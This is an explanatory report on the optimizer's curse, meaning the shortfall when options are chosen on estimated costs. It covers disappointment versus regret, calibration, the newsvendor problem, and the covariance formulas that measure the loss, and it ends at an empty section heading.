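# The Optimizer's Curse: What Is Lost by Optimising on Estimated Costs, and How the Loss Is Measured

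## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its good estimate to turn out worse than that estimate. Suppose a town's engineers estimate the cost of three bridge designs at 92, 101 and 107 million dollars, and the town builds the first. Suppose too that each design would really cost 100 million, and that the engineers' errors are honest and as likely to be too high as too low. The town then pays 8 million more than it planned, because it chose the design whose cost the engineers happened to underestimate. A town that buys many bridges this way will usually go over budget in total, even though its engineers' estimates are right on average.

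Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate a value, such as expected net present value, for each of a client's alternatives and recommend the one that ranks highest. They argued that a client who takes those estimates at face value should expect disappointment because of the selection, "not because of any inherent bias in the estimates themselves". The same effect occurs in other procedures that optimise on estimates, such as choosing a delivery route from forecast travel times.

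### The problem in symbols

A chooser picks a decision z from a feasible set Z. The decision is a list of numbers: for the bridge, (1, 0, 0) means "build the first design", and for an investor the numbers could be the amounts held in each asset. Every component has a true cost per unit, and these costs together form the vector c. The chooser wants to

minimise c·z + h(z) over all z in Z,

where c·z stands for c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … and h(z) is a part of the cost that the chooser knows exactly, such as a penalty for concentrating a portfolio. For the bridge, h is zero. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, works with the problem in this form. The set Z may be a finite list or a continuum, so the form covers choosing one bridge out of three as well as splitting a budget.

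The decision rule π takes a cost vector and returns the optimal decision for it, while the value function v returns the lowest achievable total cost for that vector.

The chooser does not have c, only an estimate ĉ. So the chooser takes the decision π(ĉ), expects to pay v(ĉ), and in fact pays c·π(ĉ) + h(π(ĉ)). The known part h is the same in the promise and in the bill, so it cancels, and what remains is

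disappointment = (c − ĉ)·π(ĉ).

For the bridge, disappointment is 100 − 92 = 8, the amount by which the bill exceeds the promised cost. Regret is a separate quantity, the difference between the bill and the lowest bill that full knowledge of c would have allowed.

This report uses three mathematical terms repeatedly. The expectation of an uncertain quantity, written E[…], is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph. The average of a concave function's values is never greater than its value at the average input.

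The value function is always concave. For a fixed decision z, the total cost c·z + h(z) is a straight-line function of c. The value function takes the lowest of these lines at each c, so it can only bend downwards.

Concavity is enough to produce the curse when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that E[ĉ] = c with the truth held fixed, because it gives E[v(ĉ)] ≤ v(c). The estimated cost of the chosen decision is therefore, on average, no higher than v(c), the lowest cost that a fully informed chooser could reach. The true cost of that decision is never below v(c). The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the true cost exceeds the estimated cost, so it cannot be negative.

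Much of the literature maximises values instead of minimising costs. A value is a cost with its sign reversed, so the chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, the value function becomes convex, and disappointment becomes the estimate minus the true value.

### Three options of equal value

Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), uses values rather than costs. Three options each have a true value of zero. The chooser sees an independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimate of each, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

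With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates' errors, whatever the options' true value. If that standard deviation is 10 million dollars for the bridge estimates, the town should expect to overspend by about 8.5 million. The expected disappointment rises from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for thirty, with each added option increasing it by less.

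The winning estimate is biased even though no single estimate is, because the chooser acts on an option's estimate only when that option wins. Over many repetitions, each of the three options wins a third of the time. Its estimate averages 0.85 when it wins and about −0.42 when it doesn't. The average over all repetitions is zero, as unbiasedness requires.

Ben-Haim shows that choosing the highest estimate shifts the whole distribution of the winning estimate. If F(x) is the probability that a single estimate falls below x, then the highest of n independent estimates falls below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because all n must fall below it. With three options, the winning estimate therefore falls below the true value one time in eight and above it the other seven. Differentiating F(x)ⁿ shows that selection multiplies the density of a single estimate by n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 3, this multiplier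 rises from 0 for the lowest estimates to 3 for the highest. It passes 1 at about a fifth of a standard deviation above the true value, so selection makes estimates below that point less likely and estimates above it more likely.

The optimizer's curse does not require normal errors or equally good options. A 2019 blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, gives the general argument. Call the option with the highest estimate k and the truly best option m. By definition, k's estimate is at least as high as m's, and k's true value is at most m's. So k falls short of its estimate by at least as much as m falls short of its own. Which option is m does not depend on the estimates, so m's shortfall averages zero, and k's must average zero or more. The average for k is exactly zero only if the same option has the highest estimate every time.

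The size of the expected disappointment depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated. Smith and Winkler give the case of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chooser picks an overestimated option 75% of the time and an underestimated one 25% of the time, so the expected disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the expected disappointment is zero. If they always move in opposite directions, one estimate is always too high, and the chooser is always disappointed by the full amount. Positive correlation is probably more common in practice, since estimates for rival options often share an input. Smith and Winkler mention competing plans for developing one oil field,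 which all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

### Options that really differ

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because only estimation error separates their estimates. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, keeping the standard deviation of each estimate at 1. The disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 are wrong because of an error in their simulation model. Their *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. The probabilities of choosing the best option in the 2006 article were correct.

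| Spacing Δ | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

In the corrected figures, disappointment still shrinks as the options get further apart, but more slowly than in the printed ones. Disappointment falls to a tenth of a standard deviation at a spacing of 1.6 in the printed figures and 2.6 in the corrected ones. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the old column.

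In the row for Δ = 1, the chooser finds the best option nearly three times in four, yet the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by more than half a standard deviation on average. Part of that shortfall comes from the wrong choices, where an inferior option needed a large error to win. The best option is also more likely to win when its own estimate is too high than when it is too low, so correct choices tend to disappoint too.

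### Oil leases, capital budgets and the name

The idea is older than its name and began with auctions. In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, then found that it had overbid. According to the trade magazine AAPG Explorer, the company had its researchers study the problem. Their work led to a 1971 article by three of its engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in which the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared. Under their strategy, the company bid only about 30% of its estimate of a lease's value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

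Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains the reasoning with the example of oil companies bidding for a tract of seabed. The tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but some companies' experts overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Companies with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts overestimated.

The logic is more settled than the evidence that oil companies really did lose money this way. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value. A second analysis of the same sales, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the firms made profits. But it also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

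The same arithmetic of taking a maximum applies to an auction and to a lone chooser, but in an auction many firms each hold one estimate of the same object, and the bidding selects among them. The winner does not see its rivals' estimates and has to infer from winning that its own was probably among the highest. It also pays a price that depends on its estimate, so it can lose money. The right bid depends on what the rivals do. Thaler points out that a larger field calls for a more aggressive bid to win, but also for a more cautious one because the risk of having overestimated is greater. In experiments he describes, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a gain of $4.68.

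The optimizer's curse is the disappointment of someone who estimates the value of several options, usually different things, and chooses the one that looks best. It can occur without rival bidders or a price. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse in auctions. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract. In the second, milder form, the tract is worth less than the experts estimated, even if the winner still makes a profit. Only the second form applies to a person choosing alone.

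Brown made that step in 1974, in a note on capital budgeting. If a firm considers many investment projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased across the full set. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, discusses this alongside a survey of financial officers at large American firms. About 80% of them thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of the respondents, 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Both may well contribute, but a firm with honest and experienced forecasters would still see its adopted projects fall short, because it would reject the projects whose forecasts were too low by chance, and their better-than-forecast returns would not be there to offset the shortfalls.

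Harrison and March, writing ten years after Brown, studied the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened, which they called postdecision surprise. They showed that disappointing surprises follow from any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the more likely the person it hires is to fall short of its expectations, but a wide search can still be worthwhile because it also leads to a better hire.

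Smith and Winkler combined these ideas in 2006. They measured how large the disappointment could be and proposed a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates to remove it.

### Trees of decisions

A group of statisticians had meanwhile arrived at the same problem independently, through decision trees. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, studied diagrams in which chance and choice alternate. Gelman (2026) returned to the subject in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, which describes a tree where chance first determines which of many situations the chooser will face. In each situation, the chooser then picks between two options whose payoffs are uncertain. The obvious way to value the tree, taking the higher of the two estimated payoffs at every choice and averaging over the situations, systematically overstates what it is worth.

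By Smith and Winkler's figures, each choice inflates the estimate by an average of 0.56 when the two options in every situation are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging does not remove this bias, because it has the same direction in every choice. In a tree that averages over a hundred such situations, the random part of the error shrinks to about a tenth of its size for a single choice, but the bias stays at 0.56.

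Successive choices increase the bias because the inflated value of a later choice feeds into the comparison at the earlier one. Two successive choices between two options amount to picking the best of four, and the bias rises from 0.56 to 1.03. Gelman adds that the optimizer in his example is not making bad decisions. Given the available information, choosing the option with the higher estimate may be right at every point in the tree, but the estimate of the tree's total value will still be too high.

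## Is disappointment the same as lost value?

Disappointment is not the same as lost value. The town that bought the bridge paid 8 million dollars more than it planned, but it lost nothing by its choice, because every other design would also have cost 100 million. If the true cost of the second design, which the engineers estimated at 101 million, had been 96 million, the disappointment would still have been 8 million, but the town would also have spent 4 million more than it needed to.

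### Splitting the disappointment

Disappointment is the bill minus v(ĉ), and regret is the same bill minus v(c). Subtracting one from the other gives

disappointment = regret + [v(c) − v(ĉ)].

The bracketed term is the lowest true cost minus the lowest estimate. For the bridge, it is 96 − 92 = 4 million. The disappointment of 8 million therefore consists of 4 million of regret and 4 million that the town could not have saved, because no design cost less than 96 million.

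In a single case the bracket can have either sign. If the engineers had estimated the first two designs at 103 and 105 million, the town would again have built the first, come in 3 million under budget and still spent 4 million more than it needed to. With unbiased estimates, though, the bracket averages zero or more, because v is concave, so E[v(ĉ)] ≤ v(c). This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and the average of the bracket is called a Jensen gap. Expected regret therefore never exceeds expected disappointment.

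That guarantee doesn't hold for biased estimates. If the engineers add 20 million to every figure, the town makes the same choices and has the same regret, but it usually comes in under budget.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same identity for companies that test several versions of a product on random groups of customers and adopt the version that scores best. They call disappointment the "selective" winner's curse and the bracket the "global" one. Terms vary a good deal in this literature. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, for example, use "regret" to mean disappointment.

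With three equally good options, disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations and regret is zero, so all the disappointment is Jensen gap. Regret is possible only when the options differ. The table splits the expected disappointment into Jensen gap and regret for options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, using Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for the total.

| Spacing Δ | Expected disappointment | Expected regret | Jensen gap |
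|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The regret column is the sum of each wrong choice's probability times its loss. At Δ = 1, for example, the chooser takes the middle option 22% of the time, which loses 1, and the worst option 5% of the time, which loses 2, so the regret is 0.32.

The last column also points to the likely error in Smith and Winkler's original 2006 article. The expected disappointment figures printed there match the Jensen gap to within about 0.01 at every spacing, which suggests that the simulation compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the option chosen. These two values are the same when the options are equally good, which is why the correction did not change the figure of 0.85.

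### One project, yes or no

The smallest case has one project and two possible decisions, to go ahead or not. Let c be the project's net cost, so a worthwhile project has a negative c. The chooser sees an estimate ĉ, which has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and goes ahead if ĉ is below zero. Not going ahead has zero cost, so v(c) is c when c is negative and zero otherwise.

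The formulas use two standard functions. The normal density φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x.

Write the estimate as ĉ = c + σe, where e is a standard normal error. The chooser goes ahead when e is below −c/σ, and the disappointment is then −σe. If the chooser stays out, the expected cost and the actual cost are both zero, and so is the disappointment. Averaging over all values of e gives

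expected disappointment = σφ(c/σ).

Regret arises only when the estimate has the wrong sign, either because the chooser accepts a bad project or because the chooser rejects a good one. Each mistake costs |c|, and its probability is Φ(−|c|/σ), so

expected regret = |c|Φ(−|c|/σ).

Berman and colleagues give the same formula for a trial of two treatments, with the difference between the treatments' true means in place of |c| and the standard error of the estimated difference in place of σ.

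| Size of c | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399σ | 0 |
| 0.75σ | 0.301σ | 0.170σ |
| σ | 0.242σ | 0.159σ |
| 2σ | 0.054σ | 0.046σ |

Disappointment is greatest for a project that exactly breaks even, where regret is zero. The chooser accepts such a project half the time, but loses nothing by either choice. For a project two standard deviations from breaking even, a wrong choice loses a lot of value but happens only about one time in 44. Regret peaks between these cases, near |c| = 0.75σ. Beyond that point, both quantities shrink, but regret becomes a larger share of disappointment, about two thirds at σ and more than four fifths at 2σ.

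Disappointment and regret often occur on different occasions, which the averages don't show. If a good project has c = −σ, the chooser rightly accepts it 84% of the time, but the accepted project falls short of its estimate by 0.29σ on average. All of the regret comes from the other 16%, when the chooser turns the project down and there is no actual cost to compare with the estimate, so an audit of only completed projects would capture all of the disappointment but miss the regret.

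A bad project with c = σ has the same two averages, but they arise differently. The chooser accepts it only 16% of the time, and it then costs on average 1.53σ more than its estimate, of which σ is regret.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, give an example that matches the case |c| = σ. A planner must decide whether to treat a population and has one observation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The alternative is worth zero. Treating everyone if the observation is positive gives an average regret of 0.1587, which is Φ(−1). The planner has a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit and otherwise loses nothing. Kitagawa and colleagues think a planner may reasonably dislike this gamble, and they propose treating only a fraction of the population when the evidence is weak. In this example, their rule raises average regret to 0.2087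 but lowers the standard deviation of regret from 0.3654 to 0.2698. The rest of this section uses average regret, as most of the literature does, but other measures are possible.

A firm that considers many projects can average the two formulas over their true costs. Suppose those costs vary smoothly and much more widely than the estimation errors, and let p be the density of projects near the break-even point. Integrating over c gives an expected disappointment of about pσ² per project and an expected regret of about half that, so roughly half of the disappointment in such a portfolio is real loss. Halving the errors would cut both to a quarter of their size, because fewer projects would be close enough to break-even for an error to matter, and those errors would be smaller.

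A remedy for disappointment may therefore do nothing about regret, or make it worse. One of the remedies Berman and colleagues compare is the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how inflated the winning score is and then subtracts that amount. The company still adopts the same version, so its regret does not change. Another is to choose the winner with one half of the data and estimate its value with the other half. This estimate is unbiased because the second half played no part in the selection, but choosing on half as much data raises the standard error of the comparison by a factor of √2. If the true difference equals one standard error in the full sample, expected regret rises from 0.159 to 0.240 of that standard error. Berman and colleagues recommend that a manager who cares only about regret choose on the uncorrected estimates. A manager who has to forecast next year's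 revenue has good reason to prefer a correction.

### Estimates around the truth, or truth around the estimate

Everything so far has held the true cost fixed and let the estimate vary around it. This is the natural way to describe a measuring instrument, and it is the sense in which an estimate is unbiased. A person who has to decide is in the opposite position, with a known estimate and an unknown true cost. An estimate is calibrated if, among all the cases where the chooser receives that same estimate, the true costs average out to it:

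unbiased: E[ĉ | c] = c  calibrated: E[c | ĉ] = ĉ.

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a county uses the average cost of similar bridges to predict the cost of its next one. If the next bridge is typical of the group, the prediction is calibrated. But it is biased, because it is too low for bridges that will cost more than average and too high for those that will cost less.

Only a perfect estimate can be both unbiased and calibrated. When estimates are imperfect, unbiased ones vary more than the true costs because their errors add to the variation in those costs, while calibrated ones vary less because they leave some of that variation unexplained.

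Smith and Winkler regard "proper conditioning" as the key to the curse, in a passage quoted in the comments on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. They explain that the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so the useful estimates are those that are right on average given what the decision maker knows.

With calibrated estimates, the curse disappears. Once ĉ is known, the decision π(ĉ) is fixed, and the expected disappointment is

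(E[c | ĉ] − ĉ)·π(ĉ) = 0.

Expected disappointment is zero for every estimate the chooser might receive, however many options there are and however the chooser uses ĉ to pick among them. This is because the estimate already allows for everything that ĉ reveals about c.

Regret remains. If disappointment averages zero, the identity above gives

expected regret = E[v(ĉ)] − E[v(c)],

and this is never negative. Jensen's inequality now works in the other direction, because the true costs are more spread out than the estimates.

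In the simplest case, the chooser knows only the mean μ of the uncertain costs and acts on it. The expected regret is then v(μ) − E[v(c)]. This is the value of perfect information, the average saving from learning the true costs before deciding. It is also the most the chooser should pay for a study, since no study can do better than reveal the true costs. Aldridge traces the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook on statistical decision theory.

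Suppose the true cost of the yes-or-no project is instead normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A chooser who acts on the mean expects to break even whether or not the project goes ahead, and on average does, so the expected disappointment is zero. With perfect information, the chooser would accept the project only when its cost was negative and would gain 0.399σ on average, so the expected regret is 0.399σ. In the earlier unbiased case, where the true cost was zero, the expected disappointment was 0.399σ and the regret was zero. If σ is 10 million dollars, a perfect feasibility study is worth about 4 million to a chooser who knows only the mean, but nothing if the project is certain to break even.

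The two figures agree because they are the same Jensen gap. In the unbiased case, v(c) − E[v(ĉ)] measures how far v falls on average when random estimates surround a fixed truth. In the calibrated case, v(μ) − E[v(c)] measures how far it falls on average when random truths surround a fixed estimate. If the spreads are normal and equal, the calculation is the same. For example, when the fixed value is σ from zero, the gap is 0.083σ in both cases. The gap is disappointment in the unbiased case, where no value is lost, but it is lost value in the calibrated case, where there is no disappointment.

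Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, calculated ordinary and calibrated estimates of the impact of features that Amazon tested on its customers in 2023. The ordinary estimate for each feature is unbiased, but the company launches only features that score well, so the sum of the ordinary estimates for launched features overstates what they achieved. The calibrated estimate combines a feature's test result with the typical impact of all features, a method known as shrinkage. For the launched features, the calibrated total was nearly 60% smaller than the ordinary total.

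Both totals cover the same launched features, so the fall of nearly 60% involves no change in regret and does not show that Amazon launched the wrong features. The size of the fall depends on the assumed distribution of true impacts. In Kessler's simulations, the calibrated estimates did better than the ordinary ones under most of the wrong assumptions he tried, but not when he understated the variance of the true impacts by a factor of more than four.

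Disappointment can still lead to loss if someone uses the inflated figures to make another decision. Kessler is concerned that companies allocate resources to product groups according to the measured impact of their launches. Using the calibrated estimates raised one group's share of the total by about 40% and cut another's by about half. A company that allocated money by the ordinary estimates could therefore fund the wrong groups even if every launch had been right.

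### What could a better decision recover?

Regret compares a decision with one that nobody could have made without knowing the true costs, so some regret may be unavoidable. Using the full-knowledge cost as a benchmark still doesn't distort the ranking of decisions. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) points out that ranking strategies by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average cost, because the average of the optimal costs is the same whichever strategy the planner picks.

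If the total cost is linear in the uncertain costs, as it is in c·z + h(z), the best decision is easy to describe. Let x stand for everything the chooser knows. For any decision z based on x, the expected total cost is

E[c | x]·z + h(z).

A decision's expected cost depends on the uncertain costs c only through their conditional mean E[c | x]. Once that mean is fixed, the variance of the costs, their skewness and the chance of an extreme value make no difference. A chooser who wants to minimise average cost should therefore treat the conditional mean as if it were the true cost, and no other use of the same information will do better on average. Any regret that remains comes from not knowing the true costs.

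Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, use this fact to split regret into two parts for linear programs, which have linear costs and constraints. The first part is the regret of the best decision that the available information allows. The second is the excess regret from acting on something other than the conditional mean. They compute this excess by treating the conditional mean as the true cost vector and measuring how much worse the chosen decision is than the best one.

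Suppose a project will either save 12 million dollars or lose 8 million, with equal probability. Its mean cost is −2 million, so the right decision is to go ahead. Half the time this loses 8 million, so the expected regret is 4 million. If someone misjudges the mean cost as +1 million and turns the project down, half the time they forgo a saving of 12 million, so the expected regret is 6 million. Better analysis of the same information would recover 2 million of that. The remaining 4 million is the value of perfect information, and only new information could recover it.

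Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that when conditional means vary smoothly across cases, excess regret is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated mean, so small errors do little harm. A small error changes the decision only when the mean is close to a point where the best decision switches, and there the two decisions have nearly the same expected cost. Both the probability of a wrong switch and the regret it causes therefore shrink with the error. They tested this on three small problems, with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as feasible sets, and found exponents between 1.980 and 2.016.

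Acting as if an uncertain quantity will equal its mean can waste value when the objective is not linear in that quantity. The standard example is the newsvendor, who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Each paper costs 3 and sells for 10, and unsold papers are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

The obvious plan is to order 50, the mean demand. If exactly 50 customers came, the profit would be 50 × 7 = 350. But on days with fewer customers the newsvendor throws papers away, and on days with more customers there are no extra papers to sell. Sales are the smaller of demand and the order, which is not a linear function of demand. For an order of q papers, average sales are q − q²/200, so the average profit is

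10(q − q²/200) − 3q = 7q − q²/20.

Ordering 50 papers, the mean demand, earns 225 on average, while the best order, 70, earns 245. The newsvendor should order more than the mean because the 51st paper costs 3 and has about an even chance of selling for 10, so it brings in about 5 on average. Extra papers are worth ordering until the chance of selling the next one falls to 30%, which happens at 70. With this demand, ordering the mean would be best only if a paper cost half its selling price.

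A newsvendor who knew each day's demand in advance would order that number and earn 7 × 50 = 350 on average. The regret of ordering 50 is therefore 125. The better order recovers 20 of this, and the other 105 can't be recovered without knowing demand in advance. Operations researchers call the 20 the value of the stochastic solution. According to Aldridge, work on bounding such gaps goes back to Madansky in 1960.

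The forecast of 50 is calibrated, but the newsvendor who relies on it expects a profit of 350 and earns 225, a disappointment of 125. Calibration removed the disappointment earlier only because the cost was linear in the quantity being forecast. To remove it here, the newsvendor has to forecast the average profit of each possible order instead of the average number of customers. The newsvendor then orders 70 and both expects and earns 245 on average. Only a better forecast of each day's demand could recover any of the 105 between this profit and 350.

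## How does the covariance between costs and decisions measure the loss?

Disappointment and regret both arise because decisions respond to costs. Suppose the law requires a town to build one particular bridge design. If the engineers' cost estimates are unbiased, the bridge comes in on budget on average, because the town cannot pick the design for having a low estimate. Learning the true cost in advance would be worth nothing to the town, because it would build the same bridge anyway. If the town can choose among several designs, it tends to build a design when its estimate is low. Errors in the estimates can then affect the choice, and better information can improve it.

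The covariance between costs and decisions measures this tendency. Costs and decisions are both lists of numbers, so the calculation takes the covariance of each component's cost with the chosen amount of that component, and adds these up:

Cov(ĉ, π(ĉ)) = Cov(ĉ₁, π₁(ĉ)) + Cov(ĉ₂, π₂(ĉ)) + …

The sum is never positive, because an optimal decision rule tends to take less of anything whose cost rises. The covariance term is the negative of this sum, so it is zero or more.

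### Disappointment

Disappointment, (c − ĉ)·π(ĉ), is an error multiplied by a decision. If the estimates are unbiased, c is the mean of ĉ, so ĉ − c is the deviation of the estimate from its mean. To calculate a covariance, it is enough to subtract the mean from one of the two quantities. Therefore

expected disappointment = −E[(ĉ − c)·π(ĉ)] = −Cov(ĉ, π(ĉ)).

In an example with three bridge designs, the true costs are equal and the estimates have independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. Each design is chosen one time in three, and when it is chosen, its estimate is 0.85σ too low on average. Its component of the decision is 1 when it is chosen and 0 otherwise, so the covariance between its estimated cost and that component is a third of −0.85σ, or about −0.28σ. Summing the three covariances and reversing the sign gives a covariance term of 0.85σ, which is the expected disappointment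 found earlier.

If the estimates have a fixed bias b, so that E[ĉ] = c + b, the formula needs one more term:

expected disappointment = −Cov(ĉ, π(ĉ)) − b·E[π(ĉ)].

When the engineers add 20 million to every figure, the covariance stays the same. The town builds exactly one bridge, so b·E[π(ĉ)] is 20 million and the expected disappointment falls by that amount. A bias in only some of the estimates also changes the choice. If the engineers underestimate one design by 50 million and σ is 10 million, the town builds that design almost every time. The covariance is then close to zero, and the bias accounts for nearly all of the expected disappointment of about 50 million.

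Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, start from the same product of error and decision. They compare a decision's value on the data used to select it (in-sample) with its value under the true costs (out-of-sample). They call the difference "in-sample optimism" and its expectation "in-sample bias". For costs, the difference is disappointment with the sign reversed.

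One of their examples has 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 each and the other 86 lose 1. The chooser has three noisy observations of every project and accepts the projects whose observations have a positive average. The errors in these averages have a standard deviation σ of about 0.82. Over a million simulations, the accepted projects had a total in-sample value of 18.36 on average but a true value of only 2.97, a disappointment of 15.39. The covariance formula gives the same figure without simulation. Each project contributes σφ(1/σ), or about 0.154, whether it is good or bad, so 100 projects contribute 15.39. Accepting only the good projects would have earned 14 rather than 2.97, so about 11 of the 15.39 is regret.

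The derivation does not rely on π being optimal, so the formula holds for any rule that turns estimates into decisions, including a bad one. Optimality adds only the guarantee that the result is not negative. If a rule ignores the estimates, the covariance is zero and the in-sample value is right on average.

### The same formula in statistics

Statisticians use this covariance to measure how much a fitted model flatters itself on its own data. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the standard formula and trace it to work by Efron in 1986 and 2004. Suppose someone fits a model to n observations y₁, …, yₙ and then collects new observations at the same inputs. The squared error per observation will on average be larger on the new data, by

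(2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)],

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for observation i. The covariance is positive because each observation pulls the fitted value towards itself. For a least-squares fit with p coefficients and noise of variance σ², the difference comes to 2σ²p/n. A straight line has two coefficients, so with 20 points and a noise variance of 1, its average squared error is 0.9 on its own data and 1.1 on the new data.

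Least squares is a case of minimising c·z + h(z). If z is the list of fitted values, the total squared error is y·y − 2y·z + z·z. Since y·y does not depend on z, the fit minimises −2y·z + z·z. The estimated cost vector is −2y, and the known part of the cost, h(z), is z·z. The negative of the covariance between −2y and z is twice the covariance between y and z, and dividing by n gives Efron's formula.

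The newsvendor's problem is harder to put in this form, because profit is not linear in demand. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive an approximate formula for such problems when the chooser has n independent observations of the uncertain quantity. They multiply how far each observation moves the decision by how fast the cost on that observation changes as the decision moves. The expected disappointment is minus the average of these products, divided by n, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n.

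Suppose the newsvendor does not know the distribution of demand but has sales records for 30 days, and chooses the order that would have earned the most on those days. At the best order of 70 papers, one more paper gains 7 on the 30% of days when demand is higher and loses 3 on the other days, so the average square of this change is 21. The curve of average profit, 7q − q²/20, has a curvature of 0.1. The approximation of Iyengar and colleagues then puts the gap between expected and actual profit at 21 / (0.1 × 30) = 7. An exact calculation gives almost the same gap, since the newsvendor expects to earn 248.4 on average and earns 241.3.

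Their approximation works only when the average cost curves around the best decision, so it does not apply directly to choices with purely linear costs, such as picking a bridge or a route. The covariance formula is exact for those choices.

### Predicted and actual savings

A chooser who faces many different cases sees the true costs vary as well as the estimates, so decisions can covary with both. If the estimates are right on average over all the cases, the expected disappointment is

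Cov(c, π(ĉ)) − Cov(ĉ, π(ĉ)).

The covariance between decisions and true costs measures how much the chooser gains from information. Lo (2008), in *Where Do Alphas Come From?*, uses it to assess fund managers. He splits a portfolio's expected return into the part that comes from its average holdings and the sum of the covariances between returns and portfolio weights. Suppose a stock gains or loses 10% each month with equal probability. A manager who holds 60% of the fund in the stock before gains and 40% before losses, with the rest in cash, earns 1% a month on average. The stock's mean return is zero, so the average holding contributes nothing and the whole 1% is covariance, which reflects the manager's skill at forecasting.

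A firm choosing projects can compare the two covariances. Let the true net costs be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the estimates add independent errors with the same distribution. The firm accepts every project with a negative estimate, which is half of them on average. According to the estimates, this saves 0.56σ per project considered, compared with accepting half at random. The actual saving is 0.28σ, half the estimated amount, and the difference of 0.28σ is the expected disappointment.

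### Why decisions move against costs

The formula for regret is harder to derive, and it relies on π being optimal. Aldridge derives it from the slope of the value function.

A supergradient of a concave function at a point is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph there and never goes below it. Where the graph is smooth, this is the ordinary slope. At a kink, every slope within a range is a supergradient. For a function of several costs, a supergradient is a list of slopes, one for each cost.

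The optimal decision π(c) is a supergradient of the value function at c. To see why, suppose the costs change from c to c′ and the chooser keeps the old decision. The bill changes by (c′ − c)·π(c). Choosing again could lower the bill but never raise it, so

v(c′) ≤ v(c) + (c′ − c)·π(c).

For example, if the price of steel rises by a dollar a tonne, a builder who uses 10 tonnes pays 10 dollars more, or less if there is a cheaper way to build at the new price. The lowest total cost therefore rises with the price of steel at a rate equal to the amount of steel in the optimal decision.

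The inequality holds for any two cost vectors p and q, in both directions. Writing it once from p to q and once from q to p, and adding the two, gives

(q − p)·(π(q) − π(p)) ≤ 0.

If only one component's cost rises, the chosen amount of that component cannot rise. Gupta and colleagues prove and use this one-cost case. If many costs change together, the amount of a component may rise even though its own cost has risen. But if each component's change in cost is multiplied by its change in amount, the sum of these products cannot be positive. This is also why the covariance between costs and optimal decisions is never positive.

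### Regret in a single case

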